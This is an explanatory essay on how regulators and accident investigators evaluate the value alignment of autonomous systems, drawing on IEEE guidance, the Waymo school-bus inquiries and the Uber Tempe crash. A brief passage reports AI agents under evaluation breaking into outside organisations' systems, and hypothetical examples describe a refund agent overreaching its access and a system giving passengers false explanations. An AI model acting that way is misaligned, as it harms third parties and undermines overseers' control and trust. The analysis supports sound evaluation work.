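# Third-party evaluation of the value alignment of AI-based autonomous systems by regulators and accident investigators

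## What third-party evaluation of value alignment is

In third-party evaluation of value alignment, someone who neither built nor operates an autonomous system assesses how well it fits the values and norms of the people it affects. A transport regulator faces this task before allowing driverless cars on city streets, and an accident investigator faces it after one of them has hit someone. *Ethically Aligned Design*, a discussion draft published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) in December 2016, covers the task under its own heading.

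Evaluating value alignment differs from an ordinary safety inspection. A brake inspector measures a stopping distance and compares it with a legal limit. No such figure exists for how long a driverless car should wait for a pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb, with a passenger on board and traffic building up behind, but people in the city still have expectations about it. An evaluator has to find out what those expectations are and what the car will do, then compare the two.

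### The terms, with two examples

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A robotaxi, which drives itself with nobody at the wheel, is one example. Another is a refund agent built on a large language model (a model that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing). A shop has given this agent access to its customer mailbox and order records, and the power to issue refunds. A navigation app is not an autonomous system, because the driver decides at every turn whether to follow it. The refund agent would not be one either if a clerk had to approve each payment.

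A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards, not from rules a programmer wrote. In the robotaxi this might be the network that detects pedestrians in camera images; in the refund agent it is the language model. People write or choose other parts, such as the robotaxi's speed limits or the refund agent's spending cap. An outside evaluator can read a coded rule to stop at red lights, but if the car has learned to creep forward while it waits, there may be no line of code to read, and the evaluator has to infer the habit from what the car does.

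A norm is a legal or social rule of conduct that a community expects the system to follow in a given role. The robotaxi is required by law to stop at a red light and expected by custom not to block a shop doorway while it waits for a fare. Data protection law forbids the refund agent to give one customer another's address, and most customers would also expect it not to pay people who make threats while stalling those who are polite. Norms vary with the role, since people tolerate behavior from an ambulance that they would resent from a taxi.

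Value alignment is the fit between what a system is disposed to do and the values and norms of the people it affects. The definition refers to disposition because evaluators want to know what the system would do, including in situations that have not come up yet. Past conduct is only evidence of this, since a robotaxi with no incidents in its first year may never have encountered a child running after a ball.

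Researchers use the term "value alignment" loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some writers mean that the machine's objective function (the quantity its planning maximises) should match a person's, while others mean something closer to a preference among norms. The review proposes defining value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, one that has to express abstract values in different settings and balance the conflicting demands of different groups. An evaluator can accept this definition but still needs to treat alignment as a state of a particular system on a particular date, because a licence or an accident report has to cover something specific. The finding then goes out of date as the software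 and the community change.

Norm conformity is the part of value alignment that an evaluator can check by comparing a system's behaviour with a stated norm, such as the rule that a robotaxi must stop at red lights. Value alignment also includes broader questions, such as whether the robotaxi shows the same consideration in poor districts as in rich ones. An evaluator can check this only after someone has specified what equal consideration requires.

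A third party is an evaluator who neither built nor operates the system: a regulator, an independent auditor or an accident investigator. Usage varies. The 2019 first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* puts users among the first parties, with designers and manufacturers, and extends the third parties to include consumer advocates, ethicists and society at large. Counting users as first parties makes sense for a company that runs a fleet of robotaxis, but less for a passenger, who has no more insight into the car than a bystander.

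### Regulators and accident investigators

A regulator decides whether a system may operate and under which conditions, while an accident investigator tries to establish why it behaved as it did. For self-driving cars, the regulator's decision has to hold for future journeys by every car in the fleet, so it rests on samples, proofs and a good deal of inference. The investigator deals with one event, one version of the software and one stretch of road, and can in principle establish what happened if the evidence has survived.

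Regulators and accident investigators therefore need different things from a developer. Under its principle of transparency, IEEE's 2016 draft proposed that certification agencies see the system's underlying algorithms and an account of how the developer verified them. For accident investigators, it proposed secure storage of sensor and internal state data. It listed the courts separately, because judges, juries and expert witnesses need to understand the system to weigh evidence, and because liability is a different question from cause.

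Neither body of evidence can replace the other, because a complete recording of one crash does not show how often such crashes will happen, and records of ten thousand simulated journeys do not show why a particular car mounted the pavement.

Value alignment concerns accident investigators as well as regulators. Suppose a robotaxi passes a cyclist too closely and knocks her down. Its cameras may have failed to detect her, which is an engineering fault. Or they may have detected her at forty metres, and the planning software left her little room because slowing down would have delayed the passenger by a few seconds. That is a failure of value alignment, and it will recur wherever a cyclist is in the way. The injury is the same in both cases, and the investigator can determine which one happened only from the car's internal records. The regulator who reads the investigator's report needs to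 know, because a better camera would not change how the software weighs a cyclist's safety against delay.

The same ambiguity arises with the refund agent. If it opens the order history of a customer who never wrote in, the shop may have set its permissions too wide, or the model may have acquired a tendency to finish the job by any available means. Quite possibly both are true, in which case the investigator has to say how much each contributed.

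In practice, regulators and accident investigators inform each other's work. A regulator's interest continues after approval. IEEE wanted evaluation before and throughout deployment, and recommended that governance bodies oversee assurance and accident investigation together.

### The problem as the IEEE posed it in 2016

The draft came out on 13 December 2016 for public comment. More than a hundred people contributed to it, most of them, by their own account, from North America and Europe. They called their proposals "candidate recommendations" because the committees had not necessarily reached agreement, and IEEE stated that the document was not a standard, so it is not binding. The draft is valuable because it set out the problem clearly, but having contributors mostly from two regions is a weakness in a text about the norms of communities.

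The committee responsible for the passage divided its subject into three steps: identify the norms of a community, build them into the system, and evaluate whether the result fits. Within the evaluation step, it distinguished two levels of transparency. The first concerns the user. A robot that works among people should let them know what it is about to do and why, and warn them when its confidence in a solution drops, so that they trust it neither too little nor too much. The second concerns a third party, who must be able to evaluate the whole system.

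Separating transparency to users from transparency to evaluators is useful because whatever a system tells its user is itself an output of the system. A robotaxi might tell its passenger that it braked for a pedestrian when it actually braked for a shadow, and the passenger would be satisfied. A system can therefore be fully transparent in the user's sense while an evaluator still knows almost nothing about it, so the evaluator has to check the explanations like any other behaviour.

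The committee then listed the obstacles to third-party evaluation. Developers train systems on data sets that the public often cannot see and that may carry biases. They do not disclose the details of their algorithms or the performance specifications of the finished product. An evaluator also has to consider where the system will be used, because adherence to human values depends on the setting. For example, driving that is appropriate for a robotaxi on a wide suburban road may be reckless outside a school. IEEE called it a serious concern that even the designers and programmers cannot verify or guarantee the value alignment of the final system. There was also no agreed method, process or standard for certifying that a system adheres to the norms people want from it.

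These obstacles differ in ways that matter for policy. Developers choose to keep data, algorithms and performance secret, and a legislature can overrule that choice, but no law can make them disclose knowledge they do not have. If the designers of a learned component cannot say what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, an evaluator with full access to their files starts from much the same ignorance. The lack of an agreed method is a separate problem, because even an evaluator who had full disclosure and understood the system well would have no standard for judging the findings.

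The committee's proposals were these:

- Designers and developers document changes to the system as part of their daily work.
- The system carries a module like an aircraft's flight recorder, which logs its changes and behaviour so that somebody can trace a fault to its source.
- Designers favour algorithms whose reasoning an outsider can follow. The example was a "consequence engine" by the roboticists Winfield, Blum and Liu, in which a robot simulates the results of its possible next actions before choosing one, so that an examiner can inspect the predictions behind each choice.
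- Regulators, together with users, developers and designers, define "a minimum level of value alignment and compliance" that a system must reach before deployment, and the means by which a third party can check it.
- Somebody also sets criteria for calling a system trustworthy, stricter where its users are more vulnerable.

Elsewhere in the draft, IEEE proposed a register in which producers or users of autonomous systems would record, among other things, the intended use, training data, sensors and reward function. This would give a regulator a good deal of useful information, including at least a record of what the developer claimed the system was for.

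The list addresses the obstacles unevenly. Documentation and logging help an investigator a great deal, but the committee conceded that they do not fully meet the need for transparency in popular machine-learning methods. For example, a log can show that a network classified a cyclist as a signpost without showing why. The preference for readable algorithms would have removed this difficulty, but it would also have ruled out the learned components that do most of the perceiving in a robotaxi and nearly all the work in a refund agent. The industry chose learned components instead. The minimum level is the boldest item, but the committee barely specified it, and the draft did not propose a scale for measuring it.

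### What the 2019 edition changed

A second version followed in December 2017, according to *EADv2 Feedback*, IEEE's collection of public comments on it. The first edition proper came out in 2019. It discusses third-party evaluation again, under the title "Challenges to evaluation by third parties", and revises the earlier position on several points.

The vocabulary moved from value alignment towards norm conformity. In 2016 the drafters already doubted whether a machine's norms should simply copy those that people apply to one another, since people might expect a machine to destroy itself to save a human. In 2019 IEEE concluded that evaluators should judge a system against the norms that the community expects this kind of system to follow, and that whoever identifies those norms should record where they differ from the norms for humans. One of its examples is a robot worker, which people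 expect to work without regular breaks.

The account of the obstacles changed less. Evaluators may lack access to the data, the algorithms may be proprietary or too mathematically complex for a common-sense explanation, and opaque specifications may prevent other software experts from verifying the result. The 2016 passage said that no agreed method existed, but the later one says there are many techniques for less inscrutable systems. It names formal verification (a mathematical proof that the system always meets a stated requirement), tests against a set of scenarios, and "red teams" that try to make the system break its norms.

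IEEE assigned methods different levels of strength so that their results could be compared. A strong method demonstrates every behaviour the system permits across a range of test scenarios. A weaker method shows only what the system did in a sample of those scenarios. In the concluding judgement, the evaluator must state how strong the method was and limit the confidence expressed accordingly.

Two evaluators might both conclude that a robotaxi gives way to pedestrians at crossings, one by proving it from the car's decision rules for every combination of inputs that the rules distinguish, and the other by watching the car at five hundred crossings. Unless the evaluators state how strong their verdicts are, a regulator might treat the two as equal. If they do, the regulator can see that the second verdict supports a claim about those five hundred crossings and, more weakly, about others like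 them. Meeting this requirement takes almost no effort, and it gives a court or a later investigator a stated claim to hold the evaluator to.

Strength measures how much of the system's possible behaviour a method covers, but not whether the norm was the right one. A perfect proof that the car always waits two seconds at a crossing is a strong result, but it is of little use to residents who need five. IEEE therefore asked evaluators both to verify that the system meets its specification and to validate that the specification matches the norms found in the community. A proof also requires access to the decision process and the reasons for each decision, so the strength of a verdict depends partly on how much the developer lets the evaluator see.

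The recommendation at the end of the 2019 passage is that developers should design, specify and document their systems so that third parties can use strong techniques. Unlike the earlier text, it doesn't mention a minimum level of alignment. This is a loss for regulators in particular, because they must eventually approve or reject a system, and a qualified statement of confidence doesn't establish how much confidence is enough. An investigator, by contrast, can simply report a cause as probable. The two texts are best read together, since the earlier one provides the idea of a threshold and the later one shows how to word the evidence.

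Other parts of the 2016 scheme lasted longer. The trade news site Tech Monitor still lists the equivalent of a flight recorder for accident investigators in its summary of IEEE's principles. IEEE (2022) has since addressed the missing method of certification by issuing criteria for certifying the accountability of autonomous systems, with up to three levels of detail that a certifier can tailor to the case. Certifiers can work with this method, but regulators may not accept it as the agreed one.

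### Why the question is now practical

The 2016 draft used driverless cars mainly as an example of a technology that would need the public's confidence. Robotaxis now carry passengers on public roads, so regulators have to decide about them with whatever methods they have. Software agents reached the same point in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had broken into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigation usually follows regulatory approval, but these intrusions happened during tests. With agents of this kind, there may be an accident to investigate before anyone has asked for permission to deploy.

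## Turning values into criteria that an outsider can check

Nearly everyone in a city wants cars to protect children, but an evaluator cannot test a robotaxi against that wish because it doesn't specify what the car should do at a particular corner. Two evaluators who share the wish could reach opposite verdicts on the same car. Someone must first turn the value into a criterion, a statement precise enough that two outsiders with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict. One example is the duty to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, which looks simple and which US states have already written into law. Federal agencies have nevertheless spent more than a year on robotaxis that broke it.

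*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) attributes the difficulty to the abstractness of values, which lets them guide people in many situations but also support opposite conclusions. Two people can both appeal to the good of the community, one to defend a polluting factory for its jobs and the other to oppose it for its smoke. Similarly, concern for the children on a bus could be a reason to wait for the bus or to get out of its way.

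### From a value to a test

The evaluator first identifies the community in which the system operates and the role it plays there. In its 2016 draft, IEEE rejected a single set of norms for all autonomous systems, because communities differ and because people expect different things of a self-driving car and a healthcare robot. For example, drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is loading children, while the British Highway Code asks drivers only to pass it slowly and carefully. Both rules protect children, but a robotaxi that followed the British rule in Austin would break the law. The community in this case includes everyone with a stake in what happens at the stop: children, parents, bus drivers, other motorists and the robotaxi's passengers.

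The next step is to collect the norms. Written law is easy to collect, but social and moral norms appear in behaviour, language and custom, so IEEE recommended that researchers from several disciplines study and document them. Behaviour can be misleading because people break norms that they hold. In a statement to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, said that human drivers had committed more than 10,000 violations a year around Austin's school buses. Someone who inferred the local norm from traffic recordings alone might conclude that drivers in a hurry are allowed to pass the buses, but the same drivers would probably say otherwise if interviewed.

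Norms also conflict. A car waiting for a school bus has a duty to keep out of the bus's way, to make room for an ambulance, and to get its passenger to work. IEEE called this "moral overload". It recommended that designers rank values as the larger groups of stakeholders would, even against the wishes of a manufacturer or client, and record their reasons. Without those reasons, an evaluator who sees the car move off can only guess whether its designers undervalued the children's safety or never thought of the case. IEEE conceded that the right order can change with context, so the ranking has to state the situations in which it applies.

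Once the norms are ranked, the evaluator can draft the criterion. The table below gives one version for the school bus, whose stop arm is a hinged stop sign that swings out from its side. The exceptions follow a common pattern in US state law, but a real evaluator would copy them from the statute in force.

| Part | Draft criterion | What the drafter still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A school bus has stopped on the same road with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out | Whether the duty starts when the arm begins to move or when it is fully out |
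| Duty | The car stops before reaching the bus and stays there until the lights are off and the arm is in | How close to the bus the car may stop |
| Exceptions | The bus is on the far side of a divided road, or its driver or a police officer waves the car on | How sure the car must be that it has read the gesture correctly |
| Conflicts | Staying put outranks keeping out of the bus's way; the car makes room for an ambulance without passing the bus | What the car does if it cannot make room |
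| Measure | Each pass counts as one violation, and the evaluator reports passes as a share of all encounters | Whether a pass with a child in the road should count for more |

The last step is validation. Checking the car against this table is verification, and the result is only as reliable as the table. To validate the table, the evaluator could show recordings of encounters to parents, bus drivers and other motorists, ask which ones they regard as violations, and compare their answers with the results of applying the criterion. The criterion might count as a violation a case where the car was already alongside the bus when the arm began to move, which few people would object to. It might also allow a case where the car stopped legally but then edged towards a child crossing in front of it. IEEE wanted people from the community to meet the machines in safe test beds before general deployment,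 and gave Japan's special zones for robot testing as an example. It listed human approval and trust among the things to measure there. These measures are risky for a robotaxi, because passengers may approve of a car that frightens people outside it.

### Why machine norms need only be compatible with human ones

A criterion built this way may differ from what people ask of one another, so IEEE preferred compatibility to similarity as the goal. Two sets of norms are compatible if people and machines can each follow their own norms without violating the other's reasonable expectations.

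A human driver stopped at a school bus can make eye contact with the bus driver and go when waved on. If a robotaxi reads gestures unreliably, residents may want it to wait until the bus's lights go off, which would delay it by a few seconds. They may also be less forgiving of its mistakes than of an inattentive driver's, because a software fault can recur in every car that runs the same release. Compatibility also limits how cautious the robotaxi can be. If it followed a stricter rule than other drivers and stood still for a minute after the bus had left, they would start overtaking it near a school.

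### The school-bus inquiries of 2025 and 2026

The US inquiries began with a news report. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped for a school bus. It then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and along the other side past the extended stop arm. On 17 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an evaluation. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this incident. NHTSA judged that there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

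Austin's school district could confirm this because its buses carry cameras that film passing cars. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a bus moments after a pupil had crossed in front of the car, while the pupil was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, NHTSA official Topka asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had done so and whether it had fixed the software. Waymo refused to suspend service during those hours, according to the district's spokesperson.

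NHTSA then wrote its own criterion. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, defines the "subject behavior" as passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload, doing so or finishing, or passing one at any time while its arm is out. This is broader than a rule about extended arms because it also covers the seconds before and after, when children may be moving. The agency also asked how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which is the denominator for a violation rate, under what criteria a car or a remote assistant could decide to proceed, and why Waymo believed that its approach complied with each applicable law. An outsider would struggle to learn any of this by watching cars.

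Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles, gave a partial answer a week later. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting at a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved on to clear the road. The software contained both a duty to wait and a duty not to obstruct, but in these encounters it wrongly prioritised the second. The recall update changed the ranking so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over waiting. It also made other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall.

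Waymo reported 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Its count is lower than the district's 19 because Waymo included only citations it had traced to the fault, while the district counted illegal passes regardless of cause. The district's five violations after 5 November are weaker evidence against the update than they appear, because some of the cars may not have received it yet.

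Later cases are harder to explain that way. At the end of January 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported 23 incidents in Austin, some of them after the recall, and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opened its own inquiry the same month.

The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on an undivided road. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the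 Waymo did, and nobody was hurt. The corrected ranking could not have helped, because it applies only once the system has determined that the bus is signalling. An evaluator who had tested only for the fault described in the recall would have missed this one, whereas a criterion based on the outcome, that no car passes a signalling bus, covers both.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency's stated reason was that most of the incidents it identified happened after the date of the remedy (quoted in Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to a blog post (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most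 Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

Both statements can be true, and neither includes a rate. The faulty release was on the road for less than three months and the updated software for nearly a year, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the update had made each encounter safer. Citations also depend on someone recording and reporting a pass. Waymo claims to handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and to do better than human drivers. To check that, an evaluator would need the number of encounters for Waymo's vehicles and for human drivers in the same places, and the same definition of a violation for both. NHTSA's query has so far established that violations continued after the update, and the agency is now investigating their cause and whether the update was adequate.

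### Three sources of criteria

In Austin the law supplied the criterion. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this the general pattern. Under "legal alignment", developers would design AI systems to follow the legal rules that would bind a person in the same position, whether or not those rules formally apply to machines. A sales agent, for example, would not make fraudulent claims about a product. In a democracy, law comes out of a public process, courts have tested it on real disputes, and it already distinguishes between roles. This saves an evaluator a good deal of work, because a legislature has identified the community and ranked at least some of the norms.

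Kolt and colleagues reasonably call legal alignment a "lower bound", since a robotaxi could obey every traffic statute and still intimidate pedestrians. Someone also has to decide which law applies and how to interpret it. A car's location determines the jurisdiction, but the refund agent from the previous section might run on a server in Ireland for a shop in Texas and write to a customer in France. Some legal concepts are also hard to apply to machines. Fraud usually requires intent, and an evaluator who reads the refund agent's messages can more easily establish that they were false than that the agent meant to deceive.

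Britain has adopted a broader legal standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. This avoids taking ordinary behaviour as the norm. If the standard in Austin had been what drivers actually do, the fact that five drivers passed the bus on 12 January would have partly excused the robotaxi. The British standard also covers situations that no statute lists. But the careful and competent driver is hypothetical, so experts will disagree about what she would have done. And if regulators apply the standard to a fleet's overall record, a company might meet it through good driving elsewhere while its cars keep passing school buses.

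Surveys and consultation can identify norms that are not in any statute. IEEE pointed to polls by the Open Roboethics initiative on care robots, one of which asked whether a robot should bring an alcoholic a drink. The answers depended on who owned the robot, which a designer might not have considered. Kolt and colleagues mention experiments in which developers took principles from public deliberation or gathered preferences from demographically diverse groups. But respondents judge a described situation, and may judge differently when a car is moving towards them. Surveys also go out of date as values change, and they may miss the people most affected. A poll of robotaxi customers, for example, would leave out most of the children at the bus stop. The Austin district's letter was in effect unsolicited consultation, and its demand that robotaxis not operate during school hours went beyond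 the rule about stopping.

The third source is the developer. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are published documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. They cover matters that the law does not, such as the tone a refund agent should take with an angry customer, and an evaluator can hold the company to them. Kolt and colleagues object that companies write these documents themselves, often choose the principles out of public view and take little public input. The principles can also conflict. The Model Spec ranks instructions by a "chain of command", but the ranking leaves some hard cases unresolved, and the guidance on a principle such as fairness amounts to a few short scenarios.

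A more fundamental weakness is that testing a system against its developer's specification is verification without validation, since a system can score perfectly even if the specification is inadequate. Waymo intended its cars to keep out of the way of buses, and a car could have passed a test of that feature alone in September 2025 while children were crossing. It is sensible to use the law as a minimum standard and treat the developer's specification as a promise to check, then ask the people affected what both have missed.

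### Value alignment and safety

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, doubts that value alignment should be so central to an assessment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that value alignment is simply a system requirement, which in engineering means a statement of what a system must do to meet its stakeholders' intentions or needs. Safety, by contrast, concerns the harm that a system may do to its surroundings, even while meeting its requirements. A developer who equates the two can call a system safe after showing only that it does what people intended.

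She illustrates the difference with a turning car. The requirement is that the car take up the appropriate lane for its turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. The safety requirement comes from asking who might get hurt when the car meets the first requirement, not from refining that requirement.

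For assurance, Khlaaf borrows a concept from the self-driving industry called the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as a motorway in clear weather. Assessors list the hazards within that domain and rate each by probability and severity. She proposes extending the method to language models, where the domain would also cover the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected and the assets at risk. A company that used one model in both medicine and marketing would need an assessment for each. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and do not certify vehicles in general.

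The Waymo recall supports her view. The requirement to keep clear of buses was well meant, but a car created the danger by acting to satisfy it. Analysts who studied hazards only on streets with school buses would have had a fair chance of asking what happens when a car should wait but its software classifies it as being in the way.

But a risk rating can miss harms that occur when a system violates a norm without malfunctioning. Suppose that one illegal pass in 10,000 ends with the car hitting a child. At Austin's rate of 1.5 passes a week, such a collision would occur about once in 128 years, and an assessor might find that tolerable for one city. Waymo argued partly along these lines, saying that no collisions had happened, that the sensors that detect pedestrians were working throughout, and that human drivers pass school buses too. A parent can accept all of this and still object, because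 the rule exists so that children can cross without having to trust each driver's estimate of the risk. The refund agent is a clearer case because nobody is in physical danger. If it pays customers who threaten it and stalls those who are polite, it may be working exactly as its designers planned.

Khlaaf can answer part of this objection. Her definition of safety covers "undesirable" effects as well as harmful ones, and one of her examples of a hazard is a language model whose biased text harms some groups more than others. But to decide which effects are undesirable, an assessor must still identify and rank the norms of the people affected. Her method also needs a probability for each hazard, and she acknowledges that nobody has a sound way to estimate these probabilities for machine-learning systems.

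Her distinction should still govern how evaluators word their findings, because conformity does not guarantee safety and a violation does not always cause harm. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a girl who had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near her school. She had minor injuries. By Waymo's account, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and its model of an attentive human driver predicted an impact at 14. If that is right, the girl was hurt even though the car may have broken no rule, whereas the cars in Austin broke the rule repeatedly and hurt nobody. NHTSA is asking whether the car should have driven differently near a school at drop-off time, so its conformity is also unresolved.

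### Who may set the minimum level

A criterion also needs a pass mark, and the groups that IEEE wanted to define this minimum level do not include children on a school bus. Elsewhere in the 2016 draft, IEEE asked designers to pay special attention to vulnerable and under-represented groups and to involve them in the work. The same duty could reasonably apply to setting the minimum.

More participants bring more disagreement. Tzeng and Dignum treat combining different people's values as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to turn many individual rankings into one collective decision, and warn against treating it as mere optimisation. In a small example with invented preferences, a city is choosing between three rules for robotaxis. Under "wait", the car stays put until the bus stops signalling. Under "yield", it waits but may move if it is blocking the bus. Under "withdraw", the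 fleet stays off the streets during school hours.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Withdraw | Wait | Yield |
| Passengers | Wait | Yield | Withdraw |
| Bus operators | Yield | Withdraw | Wait |

If each group has one vote, "wait" beats "yield", "yield" beats "withdraw", and "withdraw" beats "wait", each by two to one. Every rule loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The groups have reported their preferences accurately, so more careful surveys would not remove the cycle, and somebody needs the authority to choose a rule.

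Elected legislatures have the best claim to the authority to set the floor, because the people affected can vote them out and because their rules apply to every company. A majority can still neglect a minority, so the floor should include protections that no local vote can remove, such as the duty to wait while a child may be crossing. Requirements above the floor can vary locally. For example, a city may want robotaxis to keep away from schools at certain hours. This would narrow the domain of use, and an evaluator can check it more easily than almost anything else in this field, by establishing whether a car was on the street at 8 a.m. The law determines which public body may impose such a condition. The developer should supply evidence about what is feasible and what each option would cost, but it has too large a stake in the answer to set the level itself.

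Evaluators have a limited role in this. They can report whether a system meets the minimum and record which groups wanted a stricter one and why. In Austin, that record would include the district's letter, with its list of hours.

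## Why the whole system has to be examined

The learned component is usually the hardest part of an autonomous system for an outsider to read, so an evaluator will want to test it early and may hope to stop there. If the network that detects pedestrians is accurate, it is tempting to call the robotaxi safe to walk in front of, and if the language model is even-handed, to call the refund agent fair. Neither conclusion follows, and the reasoning takes four steps:

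1. A system harms or wrongs people through its behaviour, for example when a car fails to stop or a refund fails to arrive.
2. Several parts produce that behaviour together. One piece of software detects a pedestrian, another predicts where she is going, a third decides whether to brake, and a person may be able to overrule all of them.
3. A trade-off between values can sit in any of these parts. It can also sit in the join between two parts, meaning what one passes to the next and what the design of each assumes about the other.
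4. A favourable verdict on one part therefore does not carry over to the system, because it leaves out the trade-offs in the other parts and in the joins.

An unfavourable verdict on one part applies to the whole system more often than a favourable one does, since good planning software can do little for a car that never detects pedestrians at night. A favourable verdict can also apply to the whole system if the part has final control over the behaviour in question. If a payment server rejects every refund above $100, whatever the language model requests, an evaluator can vouch for the limit without studying the model. The evaluator still has to check that the agent has no other way to pay, such as store credit, which requires examining the rest of the system.

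Khlaaf warns against evaluating AI systems with failure modes and effects analysis, in which analysts list the ways each component can fail. The method suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures come from the design, and an analyst who looks for broken parts can miss a failure that appears only when the parts work together.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software, a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat behind the wheel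 to take over in an emergency. The software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and the left lane | None |
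| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert and plan for a gradual slowdown |

The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

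The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but this need not have been fatal, because a car should avoid a bicycle too. The larger problem was that the software discarded her past positions each time it changed her classification. It used an object's past positions, together with a goal typical of its class, to predict its path. For example, it expected a vehicle in a lane to follow the lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. So although the woman had been crossing the road for more than four seconds, the software predicted her path as if she were a series of different objects, each either standing still or moving along the next lane.

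The NTSB gives no reason for this reset, and nothing suggests that Uber chose it for a smoother ride. But the software ignored an unknown object unless it was directly in the car's path. That default favours keeping the car moving over caution, whether or not anyone intended it to.

The predictions also contained an assumption about norms, which reflected the pedestrian's legal duty better than the driver's. The software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes infer one from their movement if it classified them consistently. Arizona law requires pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk to give way to vehicles, but it also requires drivers to take due care not to hit any pedestrian on any roadway.

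Uber's priorities were clearest in the braking software. After detecting an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The fear was reasonable. Other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in about eighteen months, though the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed hard braking. Uber accepted the risk of braking late to reduce needless braking, and relied on the operator to intervene when the software was late.

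Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake. The software could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase the deceleration by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching the permitted maximum therefore took 1.4 seconds, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping from 43 mph at the permitted maximum takes about 27 metres, even if the brakes act at once. At the 9 metres per second squared that Tempe police thought the car capable of on that road, it takes about 21 metres. Harder braking might have stopped the car just short of the pedestrian or made the impact much slower. Because the software could not avoid the collision within its limits, its design prevented it from using even the permitted maximum to reduce the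 speed of impact.

Uber's system switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. Uber did this because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize competing commands, not because it wanted a smoother ride. Uber still accepted a loss of caution that its own software did not fully make up for. No federal standard required the factory braking, so the car remained legal without it.

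While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named her distraction as the probable cause. It also cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software in control.

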